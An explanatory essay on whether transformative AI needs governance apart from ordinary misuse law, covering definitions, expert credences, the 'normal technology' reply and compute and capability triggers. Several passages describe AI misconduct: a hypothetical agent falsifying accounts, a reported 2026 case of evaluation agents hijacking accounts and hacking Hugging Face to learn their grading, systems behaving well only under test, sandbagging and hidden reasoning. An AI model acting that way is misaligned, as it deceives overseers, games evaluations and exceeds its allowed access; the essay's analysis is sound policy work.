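# Governing transformative AI separately from ordinary misuse, and the expert probabilities behind the case

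## What transformative AI and misuse mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. That change has not happened, and people disagree about whether and when it will. Misuse means a person or group using a technology to do harm, and governments have long experience of responding to it. Some people who work on AI policy want separate rules for transformative AI, in addition to those for misuse. They argue that the ordinary rules would fail in the transformative scenario, and they cite expert judgements of how probable that scenario is.

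### Two cases

David Anthony Sanchez, a Florida man, impersonated a popular online streamer to make the organisers of a cryptocurrency project believe the streamer had agreed to endorse it. He opened accounts and signed agreements in the streamer's name, and sent the organisers an AI-generated recording that mimicked the streamer's voice. They transferred about $260,000 to accounts he controlled. According to WPTV's *Port St. Lucie man sentenced to nearly 4 years*, he pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, received 47 months in federal prison, and must pay his victims restitution. The government could convict him under existing law, using investigators who could follow the money, a prosecutor and a court.

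Now suppose that AI systems do most of a country's research and paid work. Nobody has broken a law, and every system works as its makers intended. Output may be growing fast, but the government has a budget problem, because most governments rely heavily on taxes their citizens pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how a state that lives on AI profits could have less reason to invest in its people, much like states that live on oil revenue. Growth doesn't necessarily fix the budget. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), designed with European countries in mind, automation moves income away from the part of the economy that pays most of the tax. Public services then have to shrink as a share of the economy to keep the deficit from widening.

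A government in that position would need revenue that does not depend on wages and another way to get income to people who own little capital, and prosecuting misuse would provide neither. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the options, from a universal basic income to taxes on computing power, robots and land. They conclude that only policies that spread capital income widely are likely to reduce inequality for long. They also warn that if a country does not build the leading systems and foreigners own the AI, the gains leave the country, with the same effect on inequality at home as if an autonomous AI had kept them.

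### How large a change counts

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for future AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a longer definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

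- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

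Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the long definition would quite likely meet the short one, though neither strictly implies the other. The difference matters for forecasts because the short definition is about a system's effects, while the first two descriptions in the long one are about what a system *could* do. A system might therefore meet the long definition as soon as its developers finish it, years before the economy has changed much.

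Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* because readers tend to take the term to mean only "a very important technology". He suspected that the confusion came from popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. By that standard, electricity and the computer were not transformative. Muehlhauser also argued that developments by 1810 may have all but guaranteed the eventual effects of industrialisation, though most came later, and that AI might similarly settle the future some decades before anyone can measure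 the result.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to sort out the looser uses of "transformative" by defining levels. All the levels involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. The levels differ in how much of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

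| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society, with a likely rise in productivity across the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Radical shifts in the measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that had seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

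Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the bottom row, although the middle row has the same name and a much lower bar. Proposals for separate rules concern the bottom row. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also ask whether the smaller changes would come first. If radical change could arrive without them, governments would have fewer warning signs and would need to prepare differently.

Other authors define transformative AI differently. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, credits Karnofsky with a definition in which the transition is also much faster than earlier ones, although his 2016 wording sets no speed. Growiec and colleagues set a stricter standard for ability, requiring machines that, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Karnofsky would accept machines that can do the tasks accounting for half the world's wages,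 or that can make a breakthrough in a single field of science.

Their version has the merit of showing exactly where an important technology ends and a transformative one begins, at least in an economic model. Production needs physical capital and a total amount of thinking work, $S$, which comes from people ($H$) and from AI ($A$):

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)A^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

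Here $\beta$ is the weight on human work, and $\omega$ measures how easily AI can replace people. If $\omega$ is below zero, production needs both. The scarcer human contribution limits what the economy can produce, however much AI there is, and human work keeps a stable share of national income. If $\omega$ is above zero (its maximum is one), AI can do the thinking alone. As AI grows, the human share of income falls towards zero, and the income goes instead to computers and robots, which are the scarce resource in this model. The model leaves out a good deal, including people's preferences and the structure of markets, so it shows the direction of change but not its timing or size.

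### Neighbouring terms

Transformative AI says what AI does to the world. The terms that people most often confuse with it say what a machine can do.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI. In 2016 Karnofsky took it to mean a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys use a stricter definition, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They include a separate question on *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

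*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work, though definitions vary widely. Growiec and colleagues use an undemanding one, "a wide range of cognitive tasks", and cite evidence that current models already meet it, but they also say that the transformation itself has not occurred. *Superintelligence* is the most demanding of these terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

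Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be, for the most part, the least restrictive of these terms. For example, a system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were poor at most other things. It would then be transformative without being AGI.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms, warns that courts in many jurisdictions read statutes by the ordinary meaning of their words. A law that used the phrase "transformative AI" without defining it could therefore apply to something much smaller than its drafters intended, for the same reason that Muehlhauser's readers misunderstood him.

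### Four sources of harm

In 2019 most discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidental failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought this division focused attention on the last step in the causal chain, and they added a third category, structural risk. Misalignment would fall under accidents in their scheme, but it deserves separate treatment because it needs a different remedy.

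Misuse is harm that a person or group causes by using a technology for a harmful purpose, as with Sanchez's cloned voice. Policies against misuse target wrongdoers by changing what they stand to gain or by denying them access to the technology.

An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Better engineering and more cautious engineers make accidents rarer.

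Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to raise reported profits, and the agent might learn to falsify the accounts. The agent has become good at the wrong task without misreading anything. Making the AI more capable would help in the car example, but here it would make the false accounts more convincing.

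Structural harm arises when a technology changes incentives, power or institutions, without a wrongdoer or a malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which on one prominent interpretation helped to start and widen the war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how to recognise structural harm, because replacing any one general or minister would have left the danger about the same. The automated economy described earlier is another example.

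These causes mix in real events. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, and engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Commercial pressure largely caused the accident, and more engineers alone might not have prevented it.

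### The ordinary approach to misuse

Governments deal with misuse mostly through law that is older than AI, starting with criminal law. In Maryland, a school athletics director was charged over a fake recording in which his principal appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The Independent's *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail* reports that he took a plea deal on one misdemeanour, disrupting school operations, which is not specific to AI. The principal also brought a civil suit against the school district, alleging that it should never have hired the man. Legislators can fill gaps in existing law with narrow new statutes, as many American states have done for AI-made election material and child sexual abuse imagery.

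Product and sector rules act earlier, before anyone is hurt. A vehicle regulator can order a recall, a medicines regulator can refuse a licence, and a bank supervisor can insist on identity checks that a cloned voice will not pass. All of these tools depend on certain conditions:

- There is a wrongdoer, and investigators can identify him. Neither a prison sentence nor an award of damages is possible without a defendant.
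- The harm has limits. In its report for 2025 the FBI separated out AI-related scams for the first time, and Fox 5 New York's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Set against the $20.9 billion in overall losses that PPC Land reports from the same source, that is about 4 per cent. It is a serious sum, and an economy can absorb it.
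- There is time to learn from cases. Maryland's legislators considered a ban on impersonating people with AI and did not pass it. They can come back to the bill with more cases in front of them, because the delay does not put a remedy out of reach.
- The institutions survive the harm. After a fraud the police, the courts and the tax office still have their staff, their budgets and their authority.

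Some of these conditions already hold only weakly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that no legitimate authority can impose rules on all countries, so much of domestic governance does not work across borders. Advocates of a separate framework argue that transformative AI could remove all four conditions at once.

### Credences, conditions and averages

Expert estimates of the chance of transformative AI are *credences*. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Experts use credences because there are too few past cases to give a reliable frequency. Karnofsky counted only two comparable transitions in about 10,000 years. In 2016, his credence that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years was at least 10 per cent. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would yield a probability of at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it would yield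 at least 1 per cent.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The two combine by multiplication:

$$P(\text{arrival and catastrophe}) = P(\text{arrival}) \times P(\text{catastrophe given arrival})$$

As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive by some date, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. Her probability that both will happen is 2 per cent, so quoting the 20 per cent without its condition would overstate the risk she sees tenfold. Multiplying the two figures only works if "arrival" means the same thing in both, which is easy to get wrong when one comes from a survey about HLMI and the other from a survey about transformative AI.

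Much of the economic writing on transformative AI is conditional in this way. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, recount that Brynjolfsson asked the contributors to a 2025 conference to suspend disbelief and assume that the technology exists. Their chapters describe what would follow if it did, so they are not evidence that it will exist.

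When many people answer, someone has to summarise the answers. The *median* is the middle answer once they stand in order; the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. Karnofsky cites a survey of leading AI researchers that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, in which respondents named the year by which they saw a 10 per cent chance of HLMI. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Five imaginary answers show how that can happen: 2020, 2022, 2024, 2030 and 2074. The middle one is 2024, and the single late answer pulls the mean to 2034. (The passing of 2024 did not refute the median respondent, who had put 90 per cent on a later date.)

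The gap between the median and the mean can be even wider when probabilities are small. If nine out of ten people give a catastrophe a 1 per cent probability and the tenth gives it 50 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 5.9 per cent, so reports on the same ten people could give very different figures.

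## The argument for a separate framework, and the main reply

People who want separate rules for transformative AI put their case in different ways, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. Transformative AI would create conditions that the ordinary rules against misuse do not allow for.
2. Those rules correct harm after it has happened, which fails if the harm is irreversible or if nobody did wrong.
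3. Governments need longer to build suitable institutions than the warning may last.
4. The probability of transformative AI is not negligible.

If these premises are true, governments should start preparing before they know whether the technology will arrive, but the premises don't settle what the preparation should be. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from much the same assumptions and conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending freely on the ability to regulate later. Others who take the scenario seriously want a licensing system for AI developers or a ban on the research.

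Whether the probability is high enough depends on forecasts and how much risk a government should accept. The other premises concern how rules and institutions work, so they can be examined first.

### How new conditions would change priorities

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, described in detail what the new conditions might be, though they wrote about superintelligence rather than transformative AI in general. In their scenario, cheap machines can do almost all human work, including research, and early systems quickly build better ones. Economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude.

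Advice for such a world runs into the problem that people want different things from government. The three authors did not want to choose one ideology, or to repeat the analysis for each. They asked instead how a person's priorities should change, whatever they were to begin with:

$$X \;\longrightarrow\; f_Y(X)$$

Here $X$ is the weight someone now gives to a policy goal, $Y$ is a set of special circumstances in the scenario, and $f_Y(X)$ is the weight the same person should give the goal in those circumstances. In the simplest case, $f$ adds a fixed amount, $a$, so $f_Y(X) = X + a$. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, with $a = 2$, someone who gives the goal a weight of 1 today should move to 3, and someone at 6 should move to 8. Both would then give the goal more weight, though they would disagree as much as before.

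In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Bostrom and his co-authors use the term for a map of political positions, where each arrow shows which way someone holding that position should move, and how far. The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern, because if every ideology needed its own rule, $f$ would be just a lookup table.

Their example is economic equality. Some people think it is a central purpose of government, while others think the state should only relieve extreme poverty. Two circumstances in the scenario matter to both groups. Inequality would tend to rise if machines replaced most workers, because income from capital is more unequal than income from wages. The world would also become so rich that helping everyone would cost very little. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of output could give every person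 $40,000 a year. That would require world output to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings. In 2017, the same income for everyone would have cost more than twice world output.

Suppose a voter cares a little about equality and would give up as much as 5 per cent of national income to guarantee everyone a comfortable living. Today she opposes the guarantee because it would cost far more than that. In the scenario she supports it, and so does a committed egalitarian. Here $f$ differs from adding a fixed amount, because it brings everyone with even a modest concern for equality to roughly the same policy and leaves a person with no such concern where he was. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world, whether people are generous at all matters more than how generous they are.

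The pattern covers people who object to redistribution because of its cost. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to tax one person for another's benefit has no reason to change his mind when redistribution becomes cheap. The authors therefore limit the claim to goals that face little objection apart from cost. They also accept that $f$ might change what people mean by equality, since some kinds of inequality could stop mattering and others could matter more.

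They apply the same reasoning to twelve goals, which they call desiderata.

| Heading | Circumstance in the scenario | Goal that deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technology could advance much further and faster than usual | Reaching safe superintelligence, and sharing its products soon |
| Efficiency | AI might destroy a great deal, or cause human extinction | Safety techniques, and conditions that encourage caution |
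| Efficiency | Failures of global coordination could be catastrophic | The ability to take drastic stabilising measures in time, if nothing less would work |
| Efficiency | Change could outrun existing institutions | Political order that adapts without chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it | Some share of the benefit for everyone |
| Allocation | Wealth could be enormous | A small part of it for causes that few people oppose |
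| Allocation | Wealth and power could concentrate or change hands abruptly, and nobody knows who would win | Continuity, so that people can plan and insure themselves |
| Population | Digital minds might be able to suffer, and people might not notice | Preventing their mistreatment |
| Population | Digital minds could multiply very quickly | Coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Policymakers would face new, deep and technical questions | Wisdom, technical understanding and thinking from first principles |
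| Process | Events could move very fast | Quick and decisive government, or a slower pace of development |
| Process | Accepted principles could stop working | The ability to adapt laws and norms |

Several of these show which ordinary rule would fail. Courts normally award compensation after an injury, which is no use if the victim is dead or the culprit cannot pay. Bostrom and colleagues mention a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk. They think fairness requires that she also share in the gains if things go well.

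Consent is another example. The law allows many agreements because both sides choose them freely. If an AI system could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's agreement would no longer show that their interests were safe. The authors suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. Voting would have a similar problem if digital minds could vote and copy themselves. A democracy would have to deny the vote to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let the rich buy influence by paying for copies.

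The most drastic item is stabilisation. If a discovery made it cheap and easy to build a device that could destroy humanity, Bostrom and colleagues think the world might need the option of a single global authority, intensive surveillance everywhere, or the suppression of dangerous knowledge.

The authors assume the scenario and do not argue that it is likely. They show only that goals would deserve different weights if superintelligence arrived roughly as they imagine. Several of their examples depend on digital minds or superhuman persuasion, which a lesser transformation might not involve.

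### AI as normal technology

The main reply accepts that AI may change the world a great deal but denies that it will do so quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said AI might be transformative on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions, but over decades.

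They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the use of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve suddenly, but the economic effects come only when people use the products, and that takes time.

Safety is one reason for delay. Epic, an American health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that is not available when a prediction would be useful. Organisations are also slow to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for measured productivity, and factories gained much from it only when their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor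 also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of work hours. The survey was taken when the technology was new, and on its own it cannot show how fast later systems will spread.

As the reply shows, the claim that transformative AI would create conditions ordinary rules do not allow for has a gap, because Karnofsky's definition does not specify how fast the change must happen. If it took sixty years, legislators could respond to harms as they appeared, as they did with unsafe garment factories, meatpacking plants and mines. The claim is much more convincing if the change takes five years.

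Speed is not the only concern, however. More time would not give a state funded by AI profits a reason to invest in its people. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, objected more simply in Persuasion that something on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal even if it takes decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI. They think the danger depends less on what a system can do than on how much power it acquires. In their view, people can limit that power with methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and restricted access. They also expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it had any important responsibilities. A system that behaved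 well only during tests could pass this check, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it.

Much of this depends on their view that AI will not be much more capable than people using AI. In 2025 they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, the worry about consent that Bostrom and his co-authors raised becomes a practical problem, and it is harder to believe that human supervisors would stay in charge.

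### Whether correction would come too late

Licensing lets ordinary rules act before harm occurs, contrary to the claim that they act only afterwards. An article on the legal site Lawfare points out that the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies. A government could license AI systems in the same way if it knew what to test for. Ordinary rules correct for unforeseen harm only after it happens. Investigators study a crash and regulators change the requirements, which works because one crash leaves the rest of the world intact.

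Narayanan and Kapoor, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, think that assessing risks beforehand suits AI poorly because so many risks become clear only in use. They think liability does better, though it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Their own discussion of social media shows how badly correcting harm afterward can go. When a car fails, it is fairly easy to establish that the product was at fault, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do to society, and regulators have been slow to act. Governments therefore already struggle with harm that has no clear culprit, and transformative AI would make that problem larger.

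Events in 2026 were a partial test of the argument. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), the agents then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how they were being graded. A prosecutor looking for someone who intended the attack would have had no obvious person to charge.

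The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that agents had taken over two user accounts and probed the site in May, before the July attack. An independent researcher in Germany discovered the May activity months later. OpenAI had disclosed part of it in August, but it acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Mandatory reporting might help, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such cases and that the European duty to report also has key limitations.

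After-the-fact correction can therefore fail because nobody notices the harm or because those who notice it keep quiet. But the incidents were not irreversible. Hugging Face survived, outside researchers traced the activity, and legislators can still tighten the rules. For irreversible harm, the premise is true almost by definition, because no later rule can repair it. The dispute is whether AI could cause such harm before smaller failures had taught people how to prevent it.

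### Whether there would be time to prepare

Winter and Bullock argue that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. International rules take longer still. Bostrom and colleagues write that well-considered international norms and institutions usually take years or decades to develop.

Officials may also fail to act on the warning they get. Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed Covid-19 as less prevalent than flu. For more than a decade the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, but the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year. Winter and Bullock fear that officials will also underestimate how fast AI advances, especially if AI systems speed up the work of building better ones.

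If diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the warning could last for decades. But in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they say this argument applies to the labour market and not to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The Hugging Face attack suggests another exception. An AI developer can use agents inside its own company before customers have any product to adopt. So there could be very little warning before a cyberattack or a loss of control inside a laboratory, even if there is a long warning before mass unemployment.

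That favours starting early, but early rules may lock in mistakes because they are hard to change. Congress tried to regulate home taping in advance with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but according to Winter and Bullock, the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in AI laws. A law that labels all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk" would cover software that merely reads scanned text as well as automated decisions about customers. A law that divides decisions only into "fully automated" and all others could discourage companies from developing new, intermediate kinds of human oversight.

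Waiting carries a similar risk. Bostrom and colleagues worry that governments could rush through ill-conceived regulation in turbulent times, and Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate clumsily, and perhaps too harshly, once it becomes alarmed. They would build the institutions early and leave most of the detailed rules for later. They would also have governments spend almost unlimited sums on this, because they think even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost.

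This deals with much of the lock-in problem. A team of experts or a testing centre can turn to new questions if the first ones prove wrong. Legal powers are more of a problem, because a power granted in preparation for an emergency is itself a rule, and a later government may use it for something else. Long lead times are therefore a good argument for building expertise and gathering information, but a weaker one for detailed restrictions on technology that does not yet exist.

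### Rules that could make other risks worse

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some kinds of preparation would do damage, not just risk wasting money. They mainly object to *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences for developers, export controls on hardware, and bans on releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run or modify it.

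If a superintelligent system might escape control, limiting development to a few companies helps, because a government can watch a few developers more easily than thousands. But if the main danger is people using AI for their own ends, the same policy concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed to the failures of those companies. When many products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Defenders may also suffer, because a model that refuses to look for software flaws cannot help a power company find the flaws in its own systems, while a determined attacker can train a different model.

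Narayanan and Kapoor instead want resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends deceptive emails to steal passwords, but the model that writes an email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore rely on email filters, safer browsers and trained users, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They would guard against biological attacks by screening orders and controlling access to dangerous materials. They would also strengthen the free press and labour markets, because they expect inequality, surveillance and concentrated power to be among the worst effects of normal AI.

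Their later essay lists three features that can make a policy extraordinary: it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is so hard to obtain. The authors see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think that rivals, especially states, can match the leading systems within months.

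Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. By their account, he believes AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its abilities emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee. He thinks this could justify governments in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Resilience is a weaker answer to his concern than to a concern about phishing, because a society can best prepare for attacks it can imagine.

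If a restriction gains even three months, defenders can use that time to repair their systems, so the shortness of the gap doesn't settle the question either. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for testing before release, which they consider a relatively mild intervention. They add that resilience needs funding, legislation and cooperation between agencies, and that the American federal government is bad at all of these. A government that takes their advice would therefore also have to start building capacity early, even if it never restricted a model.

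Another critic suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that the original essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI spreads. The same critic thinks technical progress against misalignment is as urgent as governance.

The incidents of 2026 are harder for them to answer. In 2025 they wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that keeping control of it would not require a technical breakthrough. But the Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, so a procedure meant to test a system before people relied on it caused harm.

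In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor described two ways of reading the incidents. Many people in AI safety saw a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Many security specialists saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor side partly with the security specialists, saying that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they say that controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem, and that people will keep control of more capable agents only with enough investment in new methods. This is compatible with what they wrote in 2025 but more guarded. They now propose that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that standards for how AI companies run themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

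People on the other side have called for much more. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang is well placed to know what his company is building, but his warning is a prediction, and a sceptic about diffusion can check little of it.

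### Present harms and distant ones

Some critics object to the attention the extreme scenario gets, whatever its merits. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI in September 2026. By his count this has happened at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* similarly complains that frightening stories about extinction risk drown out sober debate about regulation. If so, this would hurt people whom AI already harms, for instance through biased decisions or worse working conditions.

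It is hard to tell how much attention the scenario takes away. American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year after the open letter, and passed dozens of them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Talk of extinction did not stop ordinary lawmaking, although legislators might have done more without it. Doubt about the scenario also does not justify leaving AI unregulated. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

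Some AI policy scholars have proposed that the two camps work together without settling their disagreement. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Such agreements suit cases where a disagreement will not end soon but a practical problem is urgent. One precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries adopted without a shared philosophy of rights.

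The same scholars draw on the history of other technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists agreed on concrete goals for limiting missile defences and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and left people with a caricature of their field. These cases make it plausible that politicians listen less to experts who seem to be rival interest groups, though two cases cannot prove that unity works.

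The camps could agree on many policies. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures they think would help whatever AI turns out to be, including transparency from developers, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Winter and Bullock also want governments to have better information and more expertise. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about runaway agents could both support a law that makes companies disclose failures.

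The proposal does not help where the two views call for opposite policies. Releasing model weights openly may spread power and strengthen defenders, but a dangerous model could not be recalled once released. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that compromise will work on such questions. For now they favour cautiously promoting open models, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

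Agreement between the camps has not always led to policy. California and New York have passed transparency laws for leading AI developers, but in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, all of which have support on both sides. They put much of the blame on a federal government in which too many people can block a decision, and a truce between the camps would not change that.

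## Where laws and company policies draw the line

A special rule for transformative AI needs a *trigger*, a measurable condition that makes the rule apply. Lawmakers can base the trigger on what goes into an AI system, what the system can do, or what happens once people use it. By late 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws for the most advanced AI, and leading companies had published thresholds of their own. None of the laws uses the term "transformative AI" to define what it covers. Whether they would cover it anyway depends on their triggers and the harms they list.

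### Inputs, capabilities and effects

The input that lawmakers use most is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. For most language models, a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $D$ is the number of *tokens*, or fragments of words, it processes in training. Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold of $10^{25}$ and below the $10^{26}$ in the three American laws.

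Developers can do this calculation before they start, so they know in advance which rules apply. Outsiders can check it roughly if they know how many chips a company used and for how long. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell beforehand that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

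Compute, however, is only an indirect measure of danger. When a legal measure drifts from its purpose, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the result "governance misspecification". In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of high-performance computers, starting at 195 million theoretical operations a second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the limit six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from rivals.

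Cheaper chips can bring ordinary models above a threshold based on training compute, while better training methods can let a dangerous model stay below it. SB 53 counts the operations used for the original training and later fine-tuning, but not those used to run the finished model, so a thousand copies working together count the same as one.

A capability trigger depends instead on test results, such as whether a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. This is closer to the danger, because the rule covers a small model that can do the harmful thing and exempts a huge one that can't. But the developer gets the result only after building at least part of the model, and a low score may just mean that the testers didn't try hard enough or that the model performed badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The European Union's code of practice, reproduced in Future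 of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to guard against both. A capability trigger also needs a suitable test, and researchers have a much better idea of how to test a model's knowledge of virology than its capacity to shift power from parliaments to companies.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a trigger based on deaths, damage, profits or economic growth fits the definition best. If world output grew by 30 per cent a year, it would double in under three years, and almost everyone would agree that something extraordinary was happening, whatever the technology behind it.

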